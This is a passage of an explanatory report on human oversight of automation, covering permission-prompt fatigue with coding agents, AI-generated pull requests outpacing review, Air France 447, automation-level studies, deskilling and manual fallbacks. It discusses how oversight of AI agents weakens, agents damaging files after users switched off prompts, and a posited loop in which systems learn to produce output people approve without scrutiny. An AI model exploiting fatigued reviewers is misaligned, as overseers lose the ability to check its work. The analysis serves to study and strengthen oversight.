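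People still make a key decision in the new arrangement. Assistants used to confirm what to do at one junction after another. Now the company decides whether to tell the fleet that there is a regional outage and that cars should proceed without asking, which sets the limits within which the cars act. Whoever makes this decision has more time than an assistant with a car waiting at a junction, and can use information from outside the car, such as the electricity company's forecast for restoring power. That information may be wrong, as in December, when the forecasts were too optimistic, and a mistaken instruction would affect every car at once. The decision therefore needs more careful review than a single confirmation did, and the company needs a quick way to reverse it.

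### Why people stop reading prompts

Many requests can make people's answers worse even when there is no queue. People respond less and less to a signal that recurs without consequences. Psychologists call this habituation.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, is a notorious example. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes it in an opinion piece for Military Times. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. The errors rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. But the software also had serious flaws. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that this was giving the patient repeated overdoses.

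As with frequent false alarms, ignoring these messages was usually reasonable. They required confirmation too often and gave too little information. Fewer messages would have made a real fault stand out more, but the operator would still have needed a message that explained the fault.

Users of AI agents face both problems. Many coding agents ask permission before running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic has since made the default for many users, blocked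 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it leaves out the harm of blocking safe ones. An engineer guarding a live system would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but would have to do far better than that to match the automated check.

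These testers would probably have added little as a second safeguard. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Reviewers who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. This fits the idea that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. But the comparison is not a fair one, because most commands are probably harmless, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one.

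Some people stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but was uninformative. Such a prompt may, for example, show a short command that runs a script but not what the script does. The reports show how people come to switch off prompts, but not how risky it is, because they include only cases where something went wrong.

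A long record of approvals does not prove that staff trust the agent. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Managers also cannot rely on reviewers to report the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, users could describe times when they had checked an agent's work less carefully, but did not necessarily notice it while it was happening. Logs are more useful because they can show, for example, that reviewers now approve in two seconds what used to take them a minute.

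### When AI produces more than people can review

Software companies have the best data on what happens when output grows faster than the capacity to review it. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

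| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. On these percentages, people commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310, an increase of two thirds. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Careful reviewing by people had grown little more than the number of reviewers, and most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or reviewed only by AI.

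On the available measures, quality did not fall. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had prevented few serious faults, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss some defects and incidents, as well as changes that make code harder to maintain. Their evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but does not rule out a gradual one.

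Human review has declined unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for much of it. In *Level Up!* (2026), 24 developers with heavy review loads described challenges that can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have deliberately given up human review. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

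Where people remain in the process, they may limit the value of the additional code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. The most autonomous tools brought the cumulative increase in coding activity to 180 per cent, but projects increased by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not.

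The economists attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra AI would be useless without extra human effort, in the way that extra left shoes are useless without right ones. In a standard formula for this elasticity, with AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equally important and both starting at 1, output is:

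(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising *A* by 180 per cent, to 2.8, raises output by only 24 per cent, and unlimited AI would raise it by 26 per cent. With *A* at 2.8, 10 per cent more human effort would add more than 9 per cent. The equal weights are illustrative, not the economists' estimate, and review is only one of several possible bottlenecks, since someone also has to decide what to build and whether it is ready. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company with plenty of AI gains more from another hour of human judgement than from more code.

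### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the reported remedy was to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

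Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It did add mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a separate AWS incident in December 2025 that it attributed to misconfigured access controls.

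The public evidence does not settle what Amazon told its engineers in March, but the reported rule is worth examining because other companies may try it. A senior engineer can be a useful reviewer because they may know, for example, that a wiki page is out of date. But reviewing takes time. If a senior engineer supervises five juniors who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week, and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a week. If AI then doubles the juniors' output, they take more than 33. Unless the company frees senior engineers from other work, they will probably review changes more quickly, and their approval will add little judgement. Amazon's own account also suggests limiting how far one engineer's mistake can spread, which does not require a reviewer.

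### Comparing the remedies

The example with ten reviewers shows roughly how much each remedy can help during a spike. Without a remedy, the last request waits 40 minutes and the queue takes 100 minutes to clear.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask fewer questions: two thirds of the requests in the spike are unnecessary | No queue forms | Some of the cases that nobody sees will be wrong |
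| Rank by risk: the most urgent tenth go first | Urgent requests hardly wait, and the last of the others waits about 43 minutes | The ranking may miss urgent cases |
| Limit the machine to ten requests a minute | No queue forms at the reviewers | The work waits somewhere else |
| Call in ten more reviewers, who start 30 minutes after the spike began | The last request waits 25 minutes, and the queue clears in 36 | They arrive after the spike is over |
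| Give the machine a safe state while it waits | The wait is the same but does less harm | Some work has no safe state |

Asking people fewer questions has the largest effect, and it also reduces habituation. People seem to want this too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that use websites on a person's behalf, participants wanted to delegate routine steps but keep important decisions, such as financial ones that are hard to reverse. To arrange this, a person can approve the agent's plan instead of each step, or set limits before the work begins. The developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) did both, and also monitored agents and reviewed their output. But a sensible plan can still include a harmful step, so permissions and limits must still apply after someone approves the plan.

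How an organisation cuts the number of prompts also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several methods. Letting users choose "always allow" reduces fatigue but gradually extends what the agent can do, without anyone deciding that it should. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, works only if somebody has configured it correctly. Screening by risk is the only method in the comparison that is said to combine low fatigue with high security, but in May 2026 the study found no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode seems to be close to this. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if those reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

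The table shows that ranking requests by urgency makes the less urgent ones wait only about three minutes longer. Even with ranking, an emergency hotline should not share a queue with routine questions, because an ambulance crew cannot wait for the backlog to clear.

Limiting a machine's throughput keeps it from working faster than people can check. For example, a company could stop an agent from opening a new pull request while three of its earlier ones await review. This gives up some of the speed the company bought the agent for, and a target like the one He and colleagues studied creates pressure for more speed. They recommend setting targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip review. A robotaxi company can apply a similar limit by accepting no new trips when its queue reaches a certain length. In December,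 Waymo let passengers finish their trips and suspended the service only after more cars had got stuck.

Surge staffing suits events that last for hours, and it helps more with clearing a queue than with preventing one. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the San Francisco hearing, urged Waymo to make sure it can expand its workforce quickly in an emergency. The extra people need training and access to the systems beforehand, and the same emergency may keep them from reaching work.

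A delay does less harm when the system can wait in a safe state. Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or stops somewhere with little risk from one that pauses in a lane of traffic. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over when they cannot reach an assistant in time. That would have helped in San Francisco only if the cars could leave the junction without an answer, and many did not leave. A pull request can wait for a week without harming anyone, so a software company has less reason to hurry its reviewers.

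The bank's case falls in between. If a flagged account stays open while it waits for review, a criminal can move the money, but if the bank closes it at once, an innocent customer may be unable to pay her rent. The bank could instead delay only large transfers out until a reviewer is free, and let ordinary payments through. But with five reviewers and 600 flagged accounts a day, the queue would grow by 300 every day. A temporary hold helps during a short surge in flagged accounts, but if the bank is always short of reviewers, it has to hire more or ask them to decide fewer cases.

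## Prepare the handover from machine to person

A handover is the transfer of control from machine to person. It happens when a dosing program stops and a nurse turns to the paper charts, or when a car signals its driver to take the wheel before roadworks. The nurse and the driver each have to notice that something has changed, understand the situation, choose what to do and do it. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, treats detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system as separate problems, and a loud alarm solves only the first.

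Sudden handovers are also badly timed because, as Bainbridge noted, people usually take over when something has already gone wrong. Automation tends to stop when its data become unreliable or conditions go beyond what its designers planned for, so the person also starts with poor information.

### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air-accident investigators, reconstructs what happened next:

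1. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control followed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.
2. The copilot who was flying took the controls at once. He made large movements to keep the wings level and also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded briefly.
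3. At 2:10:16 the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He read out messages from a screen, noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague to descend. The climb slowed but did not stop.
4. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The flying copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.
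5. At about 2:11:42 the captain returned. Moments later the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalling and losing about 10,000 feet a minute.
6. At 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea. Everyone on board died.

The crew had four minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, but most of that time was of little use. The continuous stall warning began after 46 seconds, and BEA thought that by about two minutes after the disconnection only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. The original fault, a wrong airspeed reading, lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right.

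One of the copilots took control immediately, and within about 11 seconds they had recognised that something was wrong with the airspeeds. But neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which starts with memorised settings for pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and thrust. Those settings would have kept the aircraft stable while the crew worked out what had failed.

The stall warning then made the situation harder to understand, because it went silent deep in the stall. It depended on the angle at which the air met the wings, and the computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot who was flying correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

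### What went wrong in the handover

BEA attributed the accident to a combination of factors:

| Area | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Automation | The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back without any action by the crew. At times it called for the nose to go up when it should have gone down. In the new control mode, the pilot also did not have to pull harder as the aircraft slowed, so he had less chance of feeling the stall approach. |
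| Displays | The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no message showed this. No dedicated visual signal confirmed the stall warning, and a different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it became continuous. |
| Training | Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they knew one was coming. |
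| Crew coordination | The captain left without clearly naming his deputy in front of both copilots. The role fell to the less experienced one. Neither copilot explained to the other what he was trying to do. |

The investigators did not estimate how much each factor contributed, so nobody can say which single change would have saved the flight. They called the flying copilot's actions inappropriate. They found it fairly easy to attribute his first pull on the stick to surprise, but harder to explain why he kept pulling.

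Prével, Salatino and Lo Bue (2023), in *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines*, attribute the accident partly to "an autopilot malfunction", but the investigators' account does not support this. The autopilot disconnected because its airspeed data were inconsistent, which is a sensible reason to do so. The trouble was that the crew took over an aircraft with fewer protections and received a stream of messages about the consequences, but none that stated the cause.

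Other crews had struggled with the same handover. BEA compared 17 events in similar conditions and found that crews had difficulty analysing the situation and rarely used the airspeed procedure. Many of those who heard the stall warning thought it did not fit the situation. But the known events had not taken an aircraft far from its flight path, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities assumed that the procedure was controlling the risk. An organisation that looks only at outcomes can make the same mistake, so it also needs to check whether people did what the handover plan assumed.

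### Does more automation make handovers harder?

An accident has too many causes to show how much automation itself weakens people's understanding. In a laboratory experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Their loss of awareness depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working. The researchers thought people had most likely lost awareness because they were receiving information passively instead of actively processing it.

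The meta-analysis behind the "lumberjack effect" combined such results from 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (performance worsened with every step up in automation) to +1 (performance improved with every step).

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
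| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a designer cannot use them to predict how many seconds or mistakes an extra degree of automation will add. After a failure, performance was worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments, almost the same in three and better in one. Most participants were students.

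The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose or recommend actions. In experiments with this kind of automation, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance. It is still plausible that such automation does more harm, because people can let their attention drift when they no longer have to think about the situation to choose an action.

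The meta-analysis of 18 experiments found no medium level of automation that gives the benefits without the costs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels in a task where conditions kept changing. According to the meta-analysis, more automation in that experiment was associated with better situation awareness but had almost no relation to performance after a failure.

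Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about applying such findings to a real control room because, in their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that adapting the model can answer some of the doubts about using it in design. The experiments seem to be good enough reason to expect a trade-off, but not to choose a level of automation without testing it on the actual work.

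They also suggest a way to divide the work during a failure. If automating analysis reduces people's readiness to take over less than automating choice does, the machine should go on analysing for as long as its data allow, even after it has stopped acting. The computers on Air France 447 had already detected the disagreement between the airspeeds. BEA recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning that would give crews this kind of information.

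### Taking over a car

In conditionally automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver may do something else as long as she can take over when the car alerts her. With partial automation, she is supposed to keep watching the road, but designers cannot count on her doing so. Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, with some studies reporting that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

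How long the driver needs depends on what counts as taking over. Suppose she has her hands on the wheel after two seconds but needs another eight to work out what the traffic around her is doing. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 60 metres before she takes the wheel and another 250 before she understands the situation.

A driver who takes back control of a car after not steering may still need a while to settle it in its lane. She will probably do so sooner if she could predict the handover.

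A driver can steer steadily down the middle of her lane without knowing that a motorcyclist is about to overtake. To measure whether she again understands what is around her, a researcher has to ask her about the traffic or present a hazard that she can avoid only if she has understood the traffic. A test that stops timing when her hands touch the wheel will make the handover look much faster than it is.

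A driver can safely ignore the request if the car is only offering her control, but if the car cannot continue without her, a missed request can end in a crash. Urgency may make her grab the wheel sooner, but it does not give her more time to look around.

### Give people more time and less to work out

When a machine can predict that it will need help, the simplest improvement is to warn the person early. A car's map can show roadworks long before its cameras detect them. But the earlier the warning, the more often it will be unnecessary. If the car can get through 19 out of 20 sets of roadworks by itself, a request for help before each one will interrupt the driver 19 times for nothing, and she may start to ignore the requests. A quieter signal to look up and get ready, followed by a request only if the car still needs help, would reduce this problem.

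A gradual transfer gives the person one part of the task at a time. An autopilot might keep the wings level while the pilot takes over the climb or descent. But partial control can be confusing. On Air France 447, the new control mode would have held the aircraft more or less level without any input, but the pilot had to correct its roll himself. BEA thought his strong nose-up movements might have come partly from the difficulty of handling pitch and roll when they behaved differently. People need to see exactly which parts they control, and to have practised with that division before an emergency.

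Another option is to put the system into a stable state, so that the person can understand it before making any difficult choices. A car can slow down or pull over, and an AI agent can stop at a point where all the records are complete. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but pilots can keep it steady with the memorised pitch and thrust settings. A stable state helps only if it does not rely on the faulty data, and these settings do not depend on the airspeed, the measurement that has failed.

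The person also needs a summary of what the machine was doing, what changed, and which information is no longer reliable. On Air France 447 it could have been as short as "Airspeeds disagree. Autopilot off. Stall protection lost. Set pitch and thrust." Instead, the crew got a rapidly changing list of consequences. When the captain came back, his colleagues told him they had lost control and tried everything. He had not seen the situation develop and had hardly any time to ask about it.

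Longer automated tasks need a fuller summary. Suppose an AI agent stops halfway through moving 10,000 customer records to a new database. The engineer who takes over needs to know which records it moved, which one it was working on, what it tried after the first error and how to undo the last step. If the agent writes this summary, anything it has misunderstood will be wrong there too. A log kept by the database is safer, and the engineer can check the summary against it.

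Spending periods in active control prepares people for a failure. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* examined passing control between person and computer for varying lengths of time. A control-room operator might run one part of a process by hand for 20 minutes in each shift, or choose the settings while the machine carries them out. This loses some of the automation's speed and accuracy, and adds risk if the person is worse at the work, so it should happen when mistakes are easy to correct. The aim is to help the operator know what the process is doing that day, rather than to maintain a skill over several years.

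### A time budget

A time budget is a more detailed version of the comparison on the dependency map, and it shows whether a planned handover is possible. The time available runs from the first signal the person could notice to the last moment when the right action would still work. The time needed is the sum of four parts:

*time needed = notice + understand + choose + act*

The last part includes the time the action takes to have an effect, such as the seconds a car needs to brake. The figures below are invented, except that the ward totals match the earlier example of a server failure.

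| | Driver approaching roadworks | Nurse whose dosing program has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Understand | 8 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Choose | 2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Act | 4 seconds | 5 minutes |
| **Time needed** | **16 seconds** | **16 minutes** |
| **Time available** | **10 seconds** | **30 minutes** |
| Is the handover possible? | No | Yes, with 14 minutes to spare |

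The driver has ten seconds because the car is travelling at 31 metres a second (about 70 miles an hour) and detects the roadworks from 310 metres away. If it used a map to warn her a kilometre ahead, she would have about 32 seconds. If it instead braked firmly to half its speed as soon as it detected the roadworks, she would have about 17 seconds, which is just enough in theory but leaves almost no margin.

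The budget should be based on how long slow people take on bad days, because an average hides the late handovers. If drivers need 16 seconds on average and the car gives them 17, a large share will still be too late. Even if 95 per cent of drivers take over in time, 1,000 handovers a day will produce 50 late ones. The organisation must decide how many late handovers it can accept, and that number should be very small where each one could kill somebody. It should also time the whole sequence, because the four parts overlap, and test people who do not know when it will begin, because surprise can lengthen every part.

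Understanding the problem usually takes the longest and varies the most, so it helps if people can take some action first. Pilots are meant to use the memorised settings this way. They recognise that the airspeed is unreliable, set pitch and thrust, and then look for the cause. Only the recognition and the first action have to fit into the shortest deadline. But the signal has to be unmistakable and the action well practised. On Air France 447, the most noticeable signal was the autopilot disconnecting, which could have had many causes, and neither copilot had practised the response at high altitude.

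### When there is not enough time

Even with earlier warnings, slower operation and a rehearsed first action, a person may have too little time to take over. The organisation should then stop counting that person as a safeguard against that failure, because telling people to stay alert will not give them more time.

The best alternative is often for the machine to reach a safe state without help. A car that cannot get through roadworks could stop before them, and the driver could take over with no deadline. The system that stops the car should not depend on the part that has failed. If the cameras cannot see the road, for example, the car needs another sensor or a recent map to find somewhere safe to stop.

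Where no safe state exists, the organisation can limit where it uses the automation. A carmaker might allow conditional automation only on roads where the car can always give enough warning. Using less automation can also shorten the handover, because a person who is already choosing the actions has less to find out. Limiting automation makes sense only if people do the ordinary work well enough. If manual driving would cause more harm in a year than the rare failed handover does, it is better to improve the automatic fallback.

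The same time budget applies when the deadlines are much longer. If an insurer's claims program fails and the law gives the company five days to answer each claim, staff can easily notice the failure and don't have to react within seconds. But if the only two people who understand the rules need three weeks to work through the backlog by hand, the handover is as impossible as the driver's. Before the program fails, the insurer needs more trained people, a simpler manual procedure or a second way to process claims.

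## Keep the skills and the manual fallback alive

A manual fallback is a tested way of doing the essential work without the automation. An organisation can lose one when skilled staff stop practising, when new staff never learn the work, or when the staff, tools or documents needed to work by hand are gone, even if a few people still know how. On the hospital ward, an experienced nurse may have become slow at working out doses, a new nurse may never have worked one out, and the hospital may have stopped printing the paper charts. Practice would help the experienced nurse, but the new one needs teaching, and neither can do much without the charts.

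### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

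The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. But the result suggests practice should focus on working out what is happening and what to do next. A nurse who has relied on a dosing program for years can probably still give an injection, but she may not notice that a dose is too large for the patient.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

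The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

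In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The date of each examination then determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

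| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after they introduced it | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after they introduced it | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) considers this omission important. Venet Osmani, a professor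 of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The last row of the table supports these doubts. Doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection rates both with and without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly lower the rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison had already become worse at working without it.

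The doctors also did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and they had 28 years' experience on average, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain a decline within three months. If AI caused the decline, the doctors more likely got used to waiting for its marks and looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors lost motivation and focus, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on.

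A newer trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

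| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The confidence intervals also exclude a drop as large as the Polish one. However, the two studies measured different things, and three of the less experienced doctors did at most 25 examinations in the last phase.

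The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary. Even a temporary decline would matter for a fallback, because the people who take over when a server fails were usually relying on the automated system the day before.

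In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline reported in the Polish study but call it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less what a tool does reliably and pay attention to other things. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses. Sánchez likewise classes the finding as an early signal. The finding is a good reason for a hospital to measure how well its doctors work without AI, but not to assume that they have got worse.

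### Skills that people never learn

Novices have no old skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. The group with AI finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

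Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write the code tended to score below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it tended to score 65 per cent or more. These groups were small, and the participants chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The experiment also covered only one session, so it cannot show whether the gap would last.

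*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. It compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. With only three doctors in each group, one unusually talented doctor could account for much of the difference, however many patients they examined.

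The studies may conflict because the tools give different kinds of help. The colonoscopy AI marks a spot on the screen, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, look and decide, with a supervisor present. A coding assistant can produce finished code. A trainee may learn from a tool that shows her something she missed, but learn little from one that does the task for her. Neither study tested this, but it fits the better scores of the programmers who asked for explanations.

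### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires, also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train new systems on careless approvals, the systems may become better at producing output that people approve without thinking. The steps in this argument have uneven support:

| Step | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
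|---|---|---|
| People lose skills they already had | Self-reports | The Polish colonoscopy study, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI |
| Novices never acquire the skills | No direct measurement | Shen and Tamkin's experiment with a coding assistant |
| Overseers take shortcuts | Experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests | Chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy |
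| Overseers lose track of what is happening | Developers described feeling distant from the code they had to review | Endsley and Kiris's experiment with an older expert system |
| Careless approvals make later systems harder to oversee | None; a possible risk | People preferred chatbots that flattered them |

Most of the direct evidence shows people taking shortcuts, which does not prove that they have lost an ability. A developer who trusts passing tests when she is busy may still be able to find the fault if asked to look. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts could also reflect temporary fatigue.

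A better test would randomly assign engineers either to write code or to oversee agents for six months. Both groups would review the same set of agent output with planted errors at the start, after six months, and again after a few more weeks without agents. If the overseers found fewer errors than the other group at six months and had not recovered by the last test, that would be good evidence of a lasting loss of skill. None of the studies in the table did this.

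Overseeing agents could also teach people something. Programmers learn from reading their colleagues' code, and someone who reviews an agent's work carefully may see more methods than she would have tried herself. This is less likely if the agent produces far more than she can read. Skill loss is therefore plausible for people who approve agents' work all day and do little of their own, though it is unproven even for them. That possibility is enough to justify easy precautions, such as regularly working without AI.

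Mitchell and colleagues point out that rotation and breaks do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. This is useful because overseers may not notice that they are getting worse at the job.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the software in devices that linked substations to the control centres, so operators could not close the breakers remotely.

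The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within one to six hours. They could do so because the breakers had manual controls, the crews knew how to use them, and the attack had not destroyed the lines or transformers. Kim Zetter, who investigated the attack for Wired, noted that many control systems in the American grid had no manual backup.

More than two months after power was restored, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to operate breakers on site. A company that plans for six hours of manual work may have the right skills but too few people to keep going for two months.

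### Norsk Hydro on paper

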